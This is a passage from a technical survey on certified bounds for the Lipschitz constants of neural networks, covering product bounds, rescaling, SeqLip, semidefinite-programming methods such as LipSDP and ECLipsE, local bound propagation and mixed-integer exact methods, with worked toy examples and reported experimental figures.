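One can also search for the scales that make the bound smallest. Every choice of positive scales gives a valid bound, so the result is valid even if the search misses the best scales. For network A, rescaling the two neurons by λ₁ and λ₂ gives the product λ₁/λ₂ + λ₂/λ₁. The sum of a positive number and its reciprocal is at least 2, so the original weights already give the smallest product. The same calculation applies to network B. For any network with one input, one hidden layer and one output, the smallest possible product is the sum over the neurons of |input weight × output weight|.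 For network C this is 4,002, which is lower than 5,477 but still four times the true constant.

Kuang and colleagues tested rescaling on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained to at least 97% accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits. The product bound was 26.78. Using a standard optimiser to choose a scale for each of the 200 hidden neurons lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a method that solves a semidefinite program for each layer, gave 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's reduction in about a ninth of the time. Kuang and colleagues add that the remaining difference almost disappears for networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. The experiment includes no lower bound, so even 17.88 could be well above the true constant.

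The method also works for activation functions such as tanh, even though rescaling the neurons then changes the function. With one hidden layer, the Jacobian is still W₂DW₁, but the diagonal matrix D now contains the slopes of the activation function. For any positive diagonal matrix Λ, D equals Λ·D·Λ⁻¹, because diagonal matrices commute. If all slopes lie between −1 and 1, the norm of the Jacobian is therefore at most ‖W₂Λ‖·‖Λ⁻¹W₁‖, and one can choose Λ to minimize this bound.

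Other ways of writing the same function can affect the bound even more. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) computes the product bound for a small trained digit classifier using two formulas for its max-pooling layer. In the ℓ1 norm, one formula gives a bound of 2,172 and the other gives 1.8 million.

### Layers that stretch different directions

Even without activation functions, the norm of a product of matrices can be far below the product of the norms. Suppose the first layer stretches the two coordinates by 3 and 0.5, and the second stretches them by 0.5 and 3. Each layer has norm 3, so the product bound is 9. But the second layer shrinks the direction that the first one stretches, and together they multiply both coordinates by 1.5. The bound is exact only if the vector that one layer stretches most comes out pointing in the direction that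 the next layer stretches most.

This kind of misalignment matters most when a layer stretches some directions far more than others. A matrix's condition number, its largest singular value divided by its smallest nonzero one, measures this imbalance. Kuang and colleagues study a chain of square matrices whose product is the identity, so the true constant is 1. They prove that the product bound is 1 exactly when every matrix has condition number 1, meaning that it stretches all directions equally. This is because the other matrices together must undo W_K, so the product of their norms is at least ‖W_K⁻¹‖. The bound is then at least ‖W_K‖·‖W_K⁻¹‖, the condition number of W_K.

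For example, if the first matrix multiplies the two coordinates by 1000 and 1, and the second undoes this, the product bound is 1000. Rescaling the hidden neurons lowers it to 1. But if the first matrix also rotates its output by 45 degrees, and the second begins by rotating back, both neurons receive equally large weights, and no rescaling brings the bound below 1000.

Scaman and Virmaux exploit misalignment in a method called SeqLip. A ReLU layer can affect the alignment by turning neurons off, but only to a limited extent. SeqLip divides the network's Jacobian into one factor for each hidden layer:

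1. Decompose each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ.
2. Split each Σ between the two neighbouring hidden layers by taking the square roots of its entries. The first and last matrices have only one such neighbour, which receives the whole Σ.
3. For each hidden layer, find the largest norm of its factor over all ways of turning the neurons on and off.
4. Multiply these maxima.

Handling the layers one at a time leaves far fewer activation patterns to check. Four hidden layers of 20 neurons have 2⁸⁰ patterns together, but only about a million per layer. With one hidden layer, SeqLip finds the largest norm of W₂DW₁ over all patterns. For network A, the slope is 1 or −1 if one neuron is on and 0 if both are, so SeqLip gives the exact constant, 1. For network B, it still gives 2, because it includes the pattern with both neurons on, which no nonzero input produces.

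To estimate how much SeqLip could improve on the product bound, Scaman and Virmaux consider layers whose largest singular value is much larger than the rest. If the directions of greatest stretch are random and there are many neurons, the best choice of active neurons preserves only a fraction 1/π of the alignment. SeqLip then lowers the bound by a factor of about π per hidden layer, or nearly 100 for four hidden layers. The improvement was much smaller on trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, where SeqLip lowered the bound from 33.0 to 21.5 with four layers and from 19,248 to 2,463 with ten. The ten-layer reduction is a factor of 7.8, compared with an estimate of π⁹, or about 30,000, for nine hidden layers.

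Wider layers have too many patterns to try them all, so Scaman and Virmaux search for the maximum by gradient ascent. If the search misses the maximum, the result is not a certified bound, but it came within 1% of SeqLip wherever they could compute both. On AlexNet, an early image classifier, the search gave 5.5 million, compared with a product bound of 36 million. For this network, they also approximated each layer using only its 200 largest singular values.

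### How the looseness grows with depth

If each layer makes the bound too large by some factor, these factors multiply. Twenty copies of network A in a row still compute |x|, but their product bound is 2²⁰, about a million. If every weight matrix only rotates its input, the bound stays at 1 for any number of layers, so depth alone is not the cause.

Pintore and Després measured the growth on networks whose exact constant they could calculate. These networks approximate x² between 0 and 1 by subtracting smaller and smaller copies of a zigzag from x. Each zigzag comes from applying the tent function once more, which one can write as

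g(x) = 1 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x)

The slope of the whole network stays below 2, the maximum slope of x² on this interval. But in the ℓ∞ norm, the product bound adds the weights of the two neurons in g even though they are never active at the same time. Each additional tent function therefore multiplies the bound by about 4, although it only doubles the slope of the zigzag and the network divides the new zigzag by another factor of 4.

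| Hidden layers | True constant | Product bound | SeqLip | Combettes–Pesquet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 9 | 3.65 | 3.53 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 129 | 12.5 | 14.4 |
| 6 | 1.98 | 2,049 | 49.2 | 66.0 |

The last column is a bound by Combettes and Pesquet that lets neighbouring weight matrices cancel before taking norms. It writes the diagonal matrix D of activation slopes as half the identity plus half a matrix Z with entries between −1 and 1. For one hidden layer, the norm of W₂DW₁ is then at most

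½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖

In network A, W₂W₁ is 0, so this bound is 1. In network B, W₂W₁ is 2, and the bound remains 2. With ℓ hidden layers the formula has 2^ℓ terms, so evaluating it takes a lot of computation for deep networks.

Pintore and Després improve this bound for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. In each term, they replace the entries of the partly multiplied matrices with their absolute values, multiply these matrices together, and only then take the norm. The improved bound equals the true constant for every network in the table. But writing the same tent function as ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2) makes the improved bound increase steadily with depth, while the other three bounds still grow exponentially.

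They also computed the bounds for 1,000 networks with random weights, 8 inputs and hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons. These networks are small enough to compute a norm for every activation pattern, including patterns that no input produces. The largest of these norms is also an upper bound on the constant. In the ℓ∞ norm it averaged 14% of the product bound, so the product bound was typically about seven times larger than necessary, even with only two hidden layers. The improved bound averaged 29% of the product bound, SeqLip 33%, and the Combettes–Pesquet bound 45%.

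## Tighter certificates by semidefinite programming

The product bound uses only one fact about ReLU, that its Lipschitz constant is 1. But ReLU also never decreases, so its slope is never negative. Kuang and colleagues show why this matters with the function σ(μx) − σ(λx), where σ is an activation function and μ > λ > 0. Take μ = 3 and λ = 2. If the slope of σ could be anything from −1 to 1, the whole function could have a slope of 5. If the slope of σ is always between 0 and 1, the whole function has a slope of at most 3. (For ReLU, the function is just ReLU(x), with constant 1.)

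*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP. This method uses this fact for all neurons together to give a certified bound on the global Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm.

### One inequality per neuron

Compare a ReLU neuron at two inputs to the network. Let p be the change in the neuron's input and q the change in its output. Since the slope of ReLU between any two points is from 0 to 1, q lies between 0 and p. So q and p − q never have opposite signs, and

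q(p − q) ≥ 0

If the slope of an activation function between any two points is at least α and at most β, the same reasoning gives (q − αp)(βp − q) ≥ 0. For tanh, as for ReLU, the slopes range from 0 to 1. For leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number γ, they range from γ to 1. Fazlyab and colleagues also use 0 to 1 for the sigmoid, which is valid but wider than necessary.

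### Adding the inequalities

In a network with one hidden layer, if two inputs differ by Δx, the inputs to the hidden neurons differ by p = W₁Δx. If the hidden neurons' outputs differ by the vector q, the network's outputs differ by W₂q. The Lipschitz constant is at most √ρ if ‖W₂q‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² for every pair of inputs.

To prove this, LipSDP gives each neuron a multiplier tᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for values that satisfy

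‖W₂q‖² + 2·Σ tᵢqᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

for all vectors Δx and q, including combinations that the network never produces. In the actual network, every term of the sum is at least 0, so removing the sum leaves the inequality we want. Control engineers call this technique the S-procedure.

Let T be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. The inequality holds for all Δx and q exactly when the following matrix has no positive eigenvalue (the semicolon separates its two rows of blocks):

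M = [ −ρI, W₁ᵀT ; TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ]

The entries of M depend linearly on ρ and the multipliers, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimisation problem that constrains the signs of a matrix's eigenvalues. Standard solvers can find its global minimum. However, *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) points out that the condition on M is sufficient but not necessary, so √ρ is generally larger than the true constant.

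### Solving it by hand

Networks A and B are small enough to solve on paper. Both have W₁ = (1, −1)ᵀ, and we give both neurons the same multiplier t. For network A, W₂ = (1, 1), and the rows of M are

(−ρ, t, −t), (t, 1 − 2t, 1), (−t, 1, 1 − 2t)

The vector (0, 1, 1) is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue 2 − 2t, so t must be at least 1. Every vector perpendicular to it has the form (a, b, −b), and for these vectors the quadratic form of M is −ρa² + 4tab − 4tb². This is at most zero for all a and b exactly when ρ ≥ t. The smallest possible ρ is therefore 1, at t = 1, and LipSDP gives the exact constant, 1.

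One can also write this proof as an identity. If the inputs differ by r, then p₁ = r, p₂ = −r, and

(q₁ + q₂)² = r² − (r − q₁ + q₂)² − 2q₁(r − q₁) − 2q₂(−r − q₂)

The left side is the squared change in the output. The right side is r² minus three nonnegative quantities.

For network B, W₂ = (1, −1). The eigenvalue for (0, 1, 1) is now −2t, which is never positive. For (a, b, −b), the quadratic form is −ρa² + 4tab + (4 − 4t)b², so t must be greater than 1 and

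ρ ≥ t² / (t − 1)

The right side is 4.5 at t = 1.5, 4 at t = 2 and 4.5 at t = 3. Its minimum is 4, so the bound is 2. This is twice the true constant and no better than the product bound.

The bounds differ because LipSDP lets each neuron's slope vary independently. If the slopes are s₁ and s₂, both between 0 and 1, network A changes at the rate s₁ − s₂, which is at most 1 in absolute value. Network B changes at the rate s₁ + s₂, which could be 2. In the actual network B, s₁ + s₂ is always 1 because the neurons are never on together, but LipSDP doesn't capture this constraint because its inequality for each neuron involves only that neuron's input and output.

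Different multipliers for the two neurons would not help. To see why, add a bias of 1 to each neuron in network B:

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x)

This function equals 2x for x between −1 and 1, so its constant is 2. The biases cancel when we subtract the neurons' inputs, so LipSDP solves the same problem for both networks, and a valid bound must be at least 2.

### How close the bound can come

In general, a method that uses only the weights and the range of slopes has to allow for every activation pattern, because suitable biases could produce any of them. With one hidden layer, SeqLip tries every pattern, so LipSDP cannot give a smaller value, but LipSDP runs in polynomial time.

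The two methods agree for networks with one input, one hidden layer and one output. To compute the LipSDP bound for such a network, each neuron's input weight is multiplied by its output weight, and the positive and negative products are summed separately. The bound is the larger sum in absolute value. For network C, both sums are 2,001 in absolute value, so the bound is 2,001. The true constant is 1,001, and the product bound is 4,002 even after the best rescaling.

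With more inputs, LipSDP's bound can be too large even when the steepest pattern does occur. For example, the maximum-cut network for a triangle has three neurons and constant √2 ≈ 1.41. Again using the same multiplier for all neurons, the SDP requires t ≥ 3/2 and ρ ≥ 3t/2, so the smallest ρ is 9/4 and the bound is √(9/4) = 1.5. On networks of this kind, the SDP is the same as Goemans and Williamson's approximation to maximum cut, and their guarantee implies that the bound is at most 6.7% too high.

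Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP on networks with five hidden layers trained to classify MNIST digits. LipSDP's bounds were lower than those of SeqLip and the Combettes–Pesquet method. They were also close to ‖W_K · … · W₁‖, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which the researchers treat as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The researchers therefore concluded that LipSDP's bounds were almost equal to the true constants.

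For ReLU networks, however, this norm is not always a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. In network B, W₂W₁ is 2, but the constant is 1. The norm is the constant the network would have if every neuron were on, and there may be no input that turns them all on. LipSDP allows for that pattern, so it can't return a bound below the norm. The experiment therefore shows that LipSDP's bounds were close to the smallest that a method of this kind can return on those networks, but not that they were equally close to the true constants.

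### The cost of many neurons

For a deeper network, LipSDP adds up the inequalities of all the neurons in all the hidden layers. The matrix then has one row for each input and each hidden neuron, so five hidden layers of 100 neurons on a 784-pixel image give 1,284 rows. Solving an SDP takes much longer as the matrix grows. Fazlyab and colleagues measured these times, in seconds, for networks with one hidden layer on a nine-core computer:

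| Hidden neurons | One multiplier per neuron | One multiplier for the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 27.9 | 17.9 |
| 2,000 | 200.9 | 146.1 |
| 3,000 | 734.6 | 473.3 |

Doubling the neurons from 1,500 to 3,000 took about nine times as long with separate multipliers. Using one multiplier for a whole layer saves about a third of the time at most of these sizes, but it can make the bound much worse. Take the rescaled network A, (1/λ)·ReLU(λx) + ReLU(−x), with λ = 1000. Separate multipliers still give the exact constant, 1, because they can compensate for the rescaling. A single multiplier gives (λ + 1/λ)/2, or about 500, which is only half the product bound. (Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed multipliers for pairs of neurons, but that variant does not always give a valid upper bound.)

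For very deep networks, they divided the network into parts, computed a bound for each part and multiplied the results. Computing the bound for a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons took about 12 minutes with one multiplier per neuron and 4 minutes with one per layer. Multiplying the bounds has the same weakness as the product bound, but only where two parts meet rather than between every pair of adjacent layers.

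One can also solve the full problem faster by using the zeros in the matrix. With one multiplier per neuron, the matrix has nonzero blocks only within a layer or between neighbouring layers. Such a matrix has no positive eigenvalues exactly when it can be written as a sum of matrices with no positive eigenvalues, each involving only two neighbouring layers. For a network with 100 inputs and 50 hidden layers of 100 neurons, one condition on a matrix with 5,100 rows becomes 50 conditions on matrices with 200 rows, and the bound stays the same. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reformulates LipSDP to use this pattern of zeros, called chordal sparsity.

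Fazlyab and colleagues suggest handling convolutional layers by writing out their weight matrices in full, but these matrices are huge. In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) instead treat a network's layers as successive time steps of a dynamical system and go through them one at a time. Their method also covers convolutional and pooling layers.

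### One layer at a time

ECLipsE, the SDP method from the rescaling experiment, also works through the network layer by layer. In *ECLipsE* (2024), Xu and Sivaranjani split the large matrix condition into a sequence of small ones. For a ReLU network with K weight matrices, let Λᵢ be the diagonal matrix of multipliers for hidden layer i (scaled differently from T). Start with M₀ = I and compute, for each hidden layer,

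Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼·ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ

Every Mᵢ must have only positive eigenvalues. The squared bound is then the largest eigenvalue of W_K·M_{K−1}⁻¹·W_Kᵀ.

Each matrix Mᵢ defines an ellipsoid. If two inputs to the network are at most 1 apart, the change q in the outputs of layer i satisfies qᵀMᵢq ≤ 1, so it lies inside this ellipsoid. The method computes each layer's ellipsoid from the previous one, then uses the last weight matrix to bound the change in the network's output. The product bound tracks only a radius, so it treats all directions alike.

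For given multipliers, the small conditions are equivalent to the large one. ECLipsE differs from LipSDP in choosing the multipliers layer by layer. For each layer, it solves a small SDP that takes into account only the next weight matrix, and it never revises earlier choices. Its bound therefore cannot be lower than the optimum of LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron. Xu and Sivaranjani report some bounds lower than those of existing methods, which is possible only if those methods use fewer multipliers, divide the network into parts or stop before reaching the optimum.

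ECLipsE-Fast avoids SDPs. It uses a single multiplier per layer, equal to 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ, and ignores the next layer. It gives √2 for network A, whose exact constant is 1 and product bound is 2, and it gives 2 for network B. The formula for Mᵢ shows that the method's bound never exceeds the product bound, and that each hidden layer can improve on the product bound by a factor of at most √2.

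On deeper networks, Xu and Sivaranjani found that their algorithms were up to several thousand times faster than earlier SDP methods. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's running time grows linearly with the number of layers, but its memory use does not grow with depth because it keeps only a few matrices at a time. Other methods that also insert explicit formulas for the multipliers into LipSDP's condition often give tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast. Still, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that methods based on LipSDP are generally much harder to apply to large networks than the product bound.

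### Narrower slopes on a region

On a small region, many neurons use only part of their slope range. If the input of a tanh neuron stays between 1 and 2, for example, its slope stays between 0.07 and 0.42. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, therefore give every neuron its own range, and prove that narrowing a range never makes the optimal SDP bound worse. For a ball of radius δ around a chosen input, their algorithm repeats four steps for each hidden layer:

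1. Use the matrix from the previous layer to bound the Lipschitz constant of each neuron's input. The squares of these bounds are the diagonal entries of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ.
2. Evaluate the network at the centre of the ball. Each neuron's input stays within δ times its bound of the value there.
3. Find the smallest and largest slopes of the activation function over that range.
4. Choose the layer's multipliers using these slopes, and compute the matrix for the next layer.

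On the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, one neuron in network B is always on and the other is always off. Their slopes are therefore exactly 1 and 0, and the bound falls from 2 to the true value, 1. On an interval around 0, however small, both neurons can switch, so the bound remains 2.

A mistake in the slopes can invalidate the bound. For a tanh neuron whose input lies between a and b, the paper gives the largest slope as 1 − tanh²(min(|a|, |b|)). This formula is wrong when a < 0 < b, because the largest slope is then 1, at 0. For the interval from −2 to 2, the formula gives 0.07. The paper's general rule, to take the largest slope anywhere on the interval, is correct.

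In experiments, Xu and Sivaranjani found that local bounds were significantly tighter than global ones, and their method computed the local bounds several orders of magnitude faster than traditional SDP methods. As the ball shrank, the bounds approached the norm of the Jacobian at its centre.

Their method can also bound the effect of selected inputs on selected outputs. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) modifies LipSDP for a similar purpose. Its network predicts the state of an electrical grid, and a contingency, such as the loss of a power line, affects only some of the inputs. Leaving out the Jacobian columns for the other inputs gives a separate bound for each contingency.

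### The maximum norm

LipSDP bounds the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. Multiplying its bound by the square root of the number of inputs gives a valid bound for the ℓ∞ norm, but often a loose one. For the function that returns the first of 784 pixels, the constant is 1 in both norms, but the conversion gives 28.

Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020) developed LiPopt, which can bound the ℓ∞ constant directly. For a network with a single output, this constant is the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient. That norm is the largest value of ε₁g₁ + … + ε_dg_d, where g₁, …, g_d are the gradient's entries and each εᵢ lies between −1 and 1. The entries are polynomials in the neurons' slopes s, so the task is to bound a polynomial in ε and s.

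For network A, the polynomial is ε(s₁ − s₂), and the following identity proves that it never exceeds 1:

1 − ε(s₁ − s₂) = ½·[(1 − ε)s₁ + (1 + ε)(1 − s₁) + (1 + ε)s₂ + (1 − ε)(1 − s₂)]

Every factor on the right is at least 0 because ε lies between −1 and 1 and the slopes lie between 0 and 1. LiPopt can find such identities with a linear program. Allowing products of more factors can improve the bound, but the number of possible products grows quickly. Sparse networks, which have few connections, need far fewer products. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) describes LiPopt as a method for sparse networks with smooth activations, and mentions a later extension to ReLU.

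Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), who built the tool GeoLip, bounded the error of an SDP for the ℓ∞ norm when the network has one hidden layer. For a single output, the polynomial is largest when every ε is −1 or 1 and every slope is 0 or 1. Writing each slope as (1 + τ)/2, with τ equal to −1 or 1, turns the problem into a choice of signs. The SDP replaces each sign with a unit vector and each product of two signs with the inner product of their vectors. The signs are the special case in which all the vectors lie on one line, so the SDP's maximum is at least as large as the polynomial's. By a theorem of Grothendieck, it is less than 1.783 times as large, however many inputs and neurons there are.

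The corresponding factor for the Euclidean norm is √(π/2), or about 1.25. With one hidden layer and one output, that SDP gives the same bound as LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron, so LipSDP has this guarantee too. But both factors are relative to the largest value over all activation patterns, including those that no input produces. For network B that value is 2, so even solving this problem exactly would give twice the true constant.

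### Networks that differ only in their biases

Kuang and colleagues argue that SDP bounds can be arbitrarily loose because they ignore biases. In their example network of 100 neurons, the Lipschitz constant is 0 or 50 depending on the biases. LipSDP gives 50 in both cases, since the positive and negative products of weights each add up to 50 in absolute value. Adding 0.001·ReLU(x) to the network with constant 0 raises its constant to 0.001, and the bound is then about 50,000 times too large.

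LipSDP's bound does not depend on the biases, so it can be loose even when they are all zero. The two-neuron chain y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y) has no biases and always outputs 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. LipSDP gives a bound of one million, the same as the product of the layer norms, because a suitable bias on the second neuron would make the constant one million.

In deep networks these errors can multiply. Kuang and colleagues estimate that ignoring the biases can make the bound too large by a factor proportional to the width at every layer, so the overestimate can grow exponentially with depth. Their theorems concern the product bound, and they extend the conclusion to SDPs because SDPs also ignore biases.

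The argument applies to global bounds. ECLipsE-Gen-Local uses the biases because they affect the value of each neuron at the centre of the ball. If every neuron in the 100-neuron example has a bias of 1, all of them are on for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, so every slope is 1, the output weights cancel, and the local bound is 0. This advantage disappears on a large region, where most neurons can switch.

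The Lipschitz constant of a network with two hidden layers is hard to approximate even roughly, so tightening the bound further can take exponential time. According to Kuang and colleagues, *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation* (Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler, October 2026) combines an SDP with an exponential-time algorithm to reduce some of the looseness.

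## Exact values and bounds on small regions

ECLipsE-Gen-Local found the exact Lipschitz constant of network B for inputs between 0.5 and 1.5 because neither neuron can switch there. In a larger network, many neurons also can't switch within a small region. Several methods use this to compute a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant in the region, and some find the exact value if they run long enough.

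### Which neurons can switch

Interval arithmetic finds a range for every neuron's input, one layer at a time. For inputs in a box with centre c and half-width δ, the input to a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b stays within δ‖w‖₁ of its value at the centre, w·c + b. If the range contains both positive and negative numbers, the neuron is undecided. Otherwise it is fixed on or off throughout the box. ReLU turns a range from l to u into a range from max(0, l) to max(0, u), and the next layer multiplies these ranges by its weights and adds them up.

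The resulting ranges are valid but often too wide, because interval arithmetic treats the neurons' outputs as if they varied independently. In network A on the interval from −1 to 1, each neuron's output ranges from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic therefore gives their sum, |x|, a range from 0 to 2, although it never exceeds 1. A neuron in the next layer with input |x| − 1.5 then counts as undecided, even though it is always off there.

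Linear bounds are tighter because they retain the dependence on x. If the input z of an undecided neuron ranges from l to u, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line between its two end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For network A, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The two right-hand sides add to 1, so |x| − 1.5 is at most −0.5 and the next neuron is off. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used lines of this kind in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* to certify networks of up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on one processor core.

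### Multiplying ranges of slopes

An undecided neuron can have any slope between 0 and 1 in the Jacobian's product of weights and slopes. If no neuron is undecided, the norm of the product is the exact local constant. For example, network C's local constant between 0.6 and 0.8 is 1, because the slopes of the spike's three neurons cancel.

If some neurons are undecided, we can do the multiplication with intervals, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the Jacobian. Let each entry of the matrix U be the larger absolute value of the two limits. Then ‖U‖ is a certified bound for the region, because replacing the entries of a matrix with larger nonnegative numbers never lowers its norm.

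In the Euclidean norm, taking absolute values can make the bound worse than the product bound. The matrix that rotates the plane by 45 degrees has norm 1, but removing the minus sign from its one negative entry raises the norm to √2. It therefore makes sense to compute both bounds and keep the smaller one.

Weng and colleagues introduced Fast-Lip, which bounds local Lipschitz constants from such ranges. RecurJac, a 2019 refinement, works backwards through the layers and keeps more of the relations between them.

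### Linear bounds on the Jacobian

The following network shows why these relations matter:

ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 2) + 1.5)

Between −1 and 1 it equals ReLU(|x| − 0.5), so its constant is 1. The neuron with input x + 2 is always on, and the other two are undecided. If s is the slope of the first inner neuron and t is the slope of the outer one, the slope of the network is 2ts − t. Working backwards with intervals, 2ts ranges from 0 to 2 and −t from −1 to 0, so the bound is 2. But 2ts is at most 2t, so the whole slope lies between −t and t, and the bound is 1. (Multiplying the intervals forwards from the input also gives 1 here, so the result can depend on the order.)

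Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, apply this idea to every undecided neuron. Let J be the coefficient that arrives at a neuron from the later layers, and suppose it lies between L and U. Multiplying J by a slope between 0 and 1 gives a number between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). If J cannot change sign, these limits are already linear in J. If it can, Shi and colleagues use two straight lines:

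L(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ slope × J ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L)

These are provably the tightest linear bounds. In this case RecurJac uses only the interval from L to U. For example, when L = −1.5, U = 1.5 and J = −1, the true range is −1 to 0. The linear bounds give −1.25 to 0.25, and RecurJac's interval gives −1.5 to 1.5.

To tighten the result, Shi and colleagues use branch and bound, which divides a problem into cases and bounds each one separately. They take the case with the largest bound, choose an undecided neuron, and split the case into one where the neuron is on and one where it is off. They choose the neuron using a score, which is the area between the two lines multiplied by the neuron's weight in the final bound. The largest bound among the remaining cases is valid for the region at every step, so the process can stop at any time.

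Shi and colleagues tested the method in the ℓ∞ norm on a three-layer network with 16 inputs and 64 neurons per hidden layer:

| Half-width of the box | Exact constant | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Linear bounds with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
| 0.1 | not found in 1,000 s | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
| 0.2 | not found in 1,000 s | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

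The linear bounds took 4 to 6 seconds without splitting. At half-width 0.2, most of the advantage of a small region is gone. Shi and colleagues report a layerwise product of 33.02 for this network, which is lower than two of the three bounds in the last row. An interval bound cannot exceed the product of the layers' ℓ∞ norms, so 33.02 probably comes from spectral norms converted to the ℓ∞ norm.

At half-width 0.05, the splitting ended after 14 seconds, within its 60-second limit, but its result was above the exact constant, probably because fixing one neuron leaves the ranges of the others unchanged. On network B around 0, this procedure would reach a case with both neurons on and return 2, although no region has both on.

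The method also works on convolutional networks that are far too large for exact methods. On a six-layer classifier for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the average bound was 25,096, compared with 714,189 using RecurJac's intervals. Each image took about 137 seconds. Splitting helps less on large networks because they have so many neurons to split. For a small MNIST network with 20 neurons per hidden layer, a minute of splitting lowered the average bound from 688 to 397, but for a convolutional MNIST network the bound only fell from 5,473 to 5,459. Shi and colleagues say that networks with tens of convolutional layers remain difficult, and that the bounds may be much looser in the Euclidean norm.

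Bounds on individual entries of the Jacobian can also show that an output increases with an input. This holds throughout a region if the lower bound on the corresponding entry is positive there. Shi and colleagues used this to check a network that predicts whether a person has a high income. They proved for 98 of 100 people that the predicted score rises with weekly working hours when all other features stay the same, compared with 95 using RecurJac.

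### A local bound for training

Training needs a new bound at every step, so the computation has to be fast. Huang, Zhang and colleagues proposed a local version of the Euclidean product bound in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021). For each image, they find the neurons that are off throughout a small ball around it. For each of these neurons, they delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it, then multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices. Deleting a row or column never increases a spectral norm, so the local bound is never above the global one.

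On network B between 0.5 and 1.5, this removes the second neuron and lowers the bound from 2 to 1. On network C between 0.6 and 0.8, it removes only the neuron with input −x and lowers the bound from 5,477 to about 4,899, whereas an interval Jacobian gives exactly 1. Neurons that are always on remain in the matrices, and the product of norms does not account for their cancellation.

Huang and colleagues therefore change the network so that more neurons have constant outputs. They cap each ReLU at a learned threshold and delete neurons that stay above it or stay off. An extra penalty during training pushes neurons into one of these two states. The same approach works for MaxMin, an activation function that sorts neurons in pairs, with an upper limit on the larger output and a lower limit on the smaller one.

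Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably still would after any change up to a given size. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, for changes of Euclidean length up to 36/255, an existing method that trains with the global bound achieved 51.3%. Applying the local bound to that finished network raised the figure to 51.8%, while training with the local bound instead raised it to 54.3%, so most of the gain came from the network adapting to the bound.

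The local bound requires a separate run of the power method for every image and layer. Huang and colleagues save the vectors from one pass through the training data and start the next pass from them. When they instead ran two steps from random vectors, certified accuracy was only 0.5% because the estimated norms were inaccurate. At test time, the global bound certified 51.0% of the images and the network misclassified another 35.2%, either outright or under attack, so only the remaining 13.8% needed the local computation.

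### Neuron states as integer variables

Exact methods must consider every activation pattern that occurs in the region and exclude those that do not. LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, does this with a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, and some of its variables must be whole numbers. LipMIP gives each undecided neuron a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the neuron's input z ranges from l to u, two constraints connect a to z:

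l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a

For a = 1 they require z to be between 0 and u, and for a = 0 between l and 0. (The constraints in the paper's appendix are different and would exclude some valid inputs. With l = −3 and u = 1, they allow no input of −2 in either state.)

The program also has to represent the Jacobian, in which slopes multiply coefficients. The product y of a and a coefficient J between L and U, with L ≤ 0 ≤ U, satisfies four linear constraints:

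L·a ≤ y ≤ U·a and J − U(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ J − L(1 − a)

These constraints force y to be 0 when a = 0 and J when a = 1. The same variable a appears in the constraints on z, so the program cannot combine slopes that no single input produces together. Jordan and Dimakis use the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms because linear constraints and further on-off variables can express these norms but not the Euclidean norm.

Network B is an exception. At x = 0 both neurons receive 0, so the constraints allow a = 1 for both, and the program returns 2. Jordan and Dimakis exclude such coincidences by assuming that the network is in general position, which implies that no two neurons of a one-input network switch at the same point. They prove that almost all choices of weights and biases satisfy this condition.

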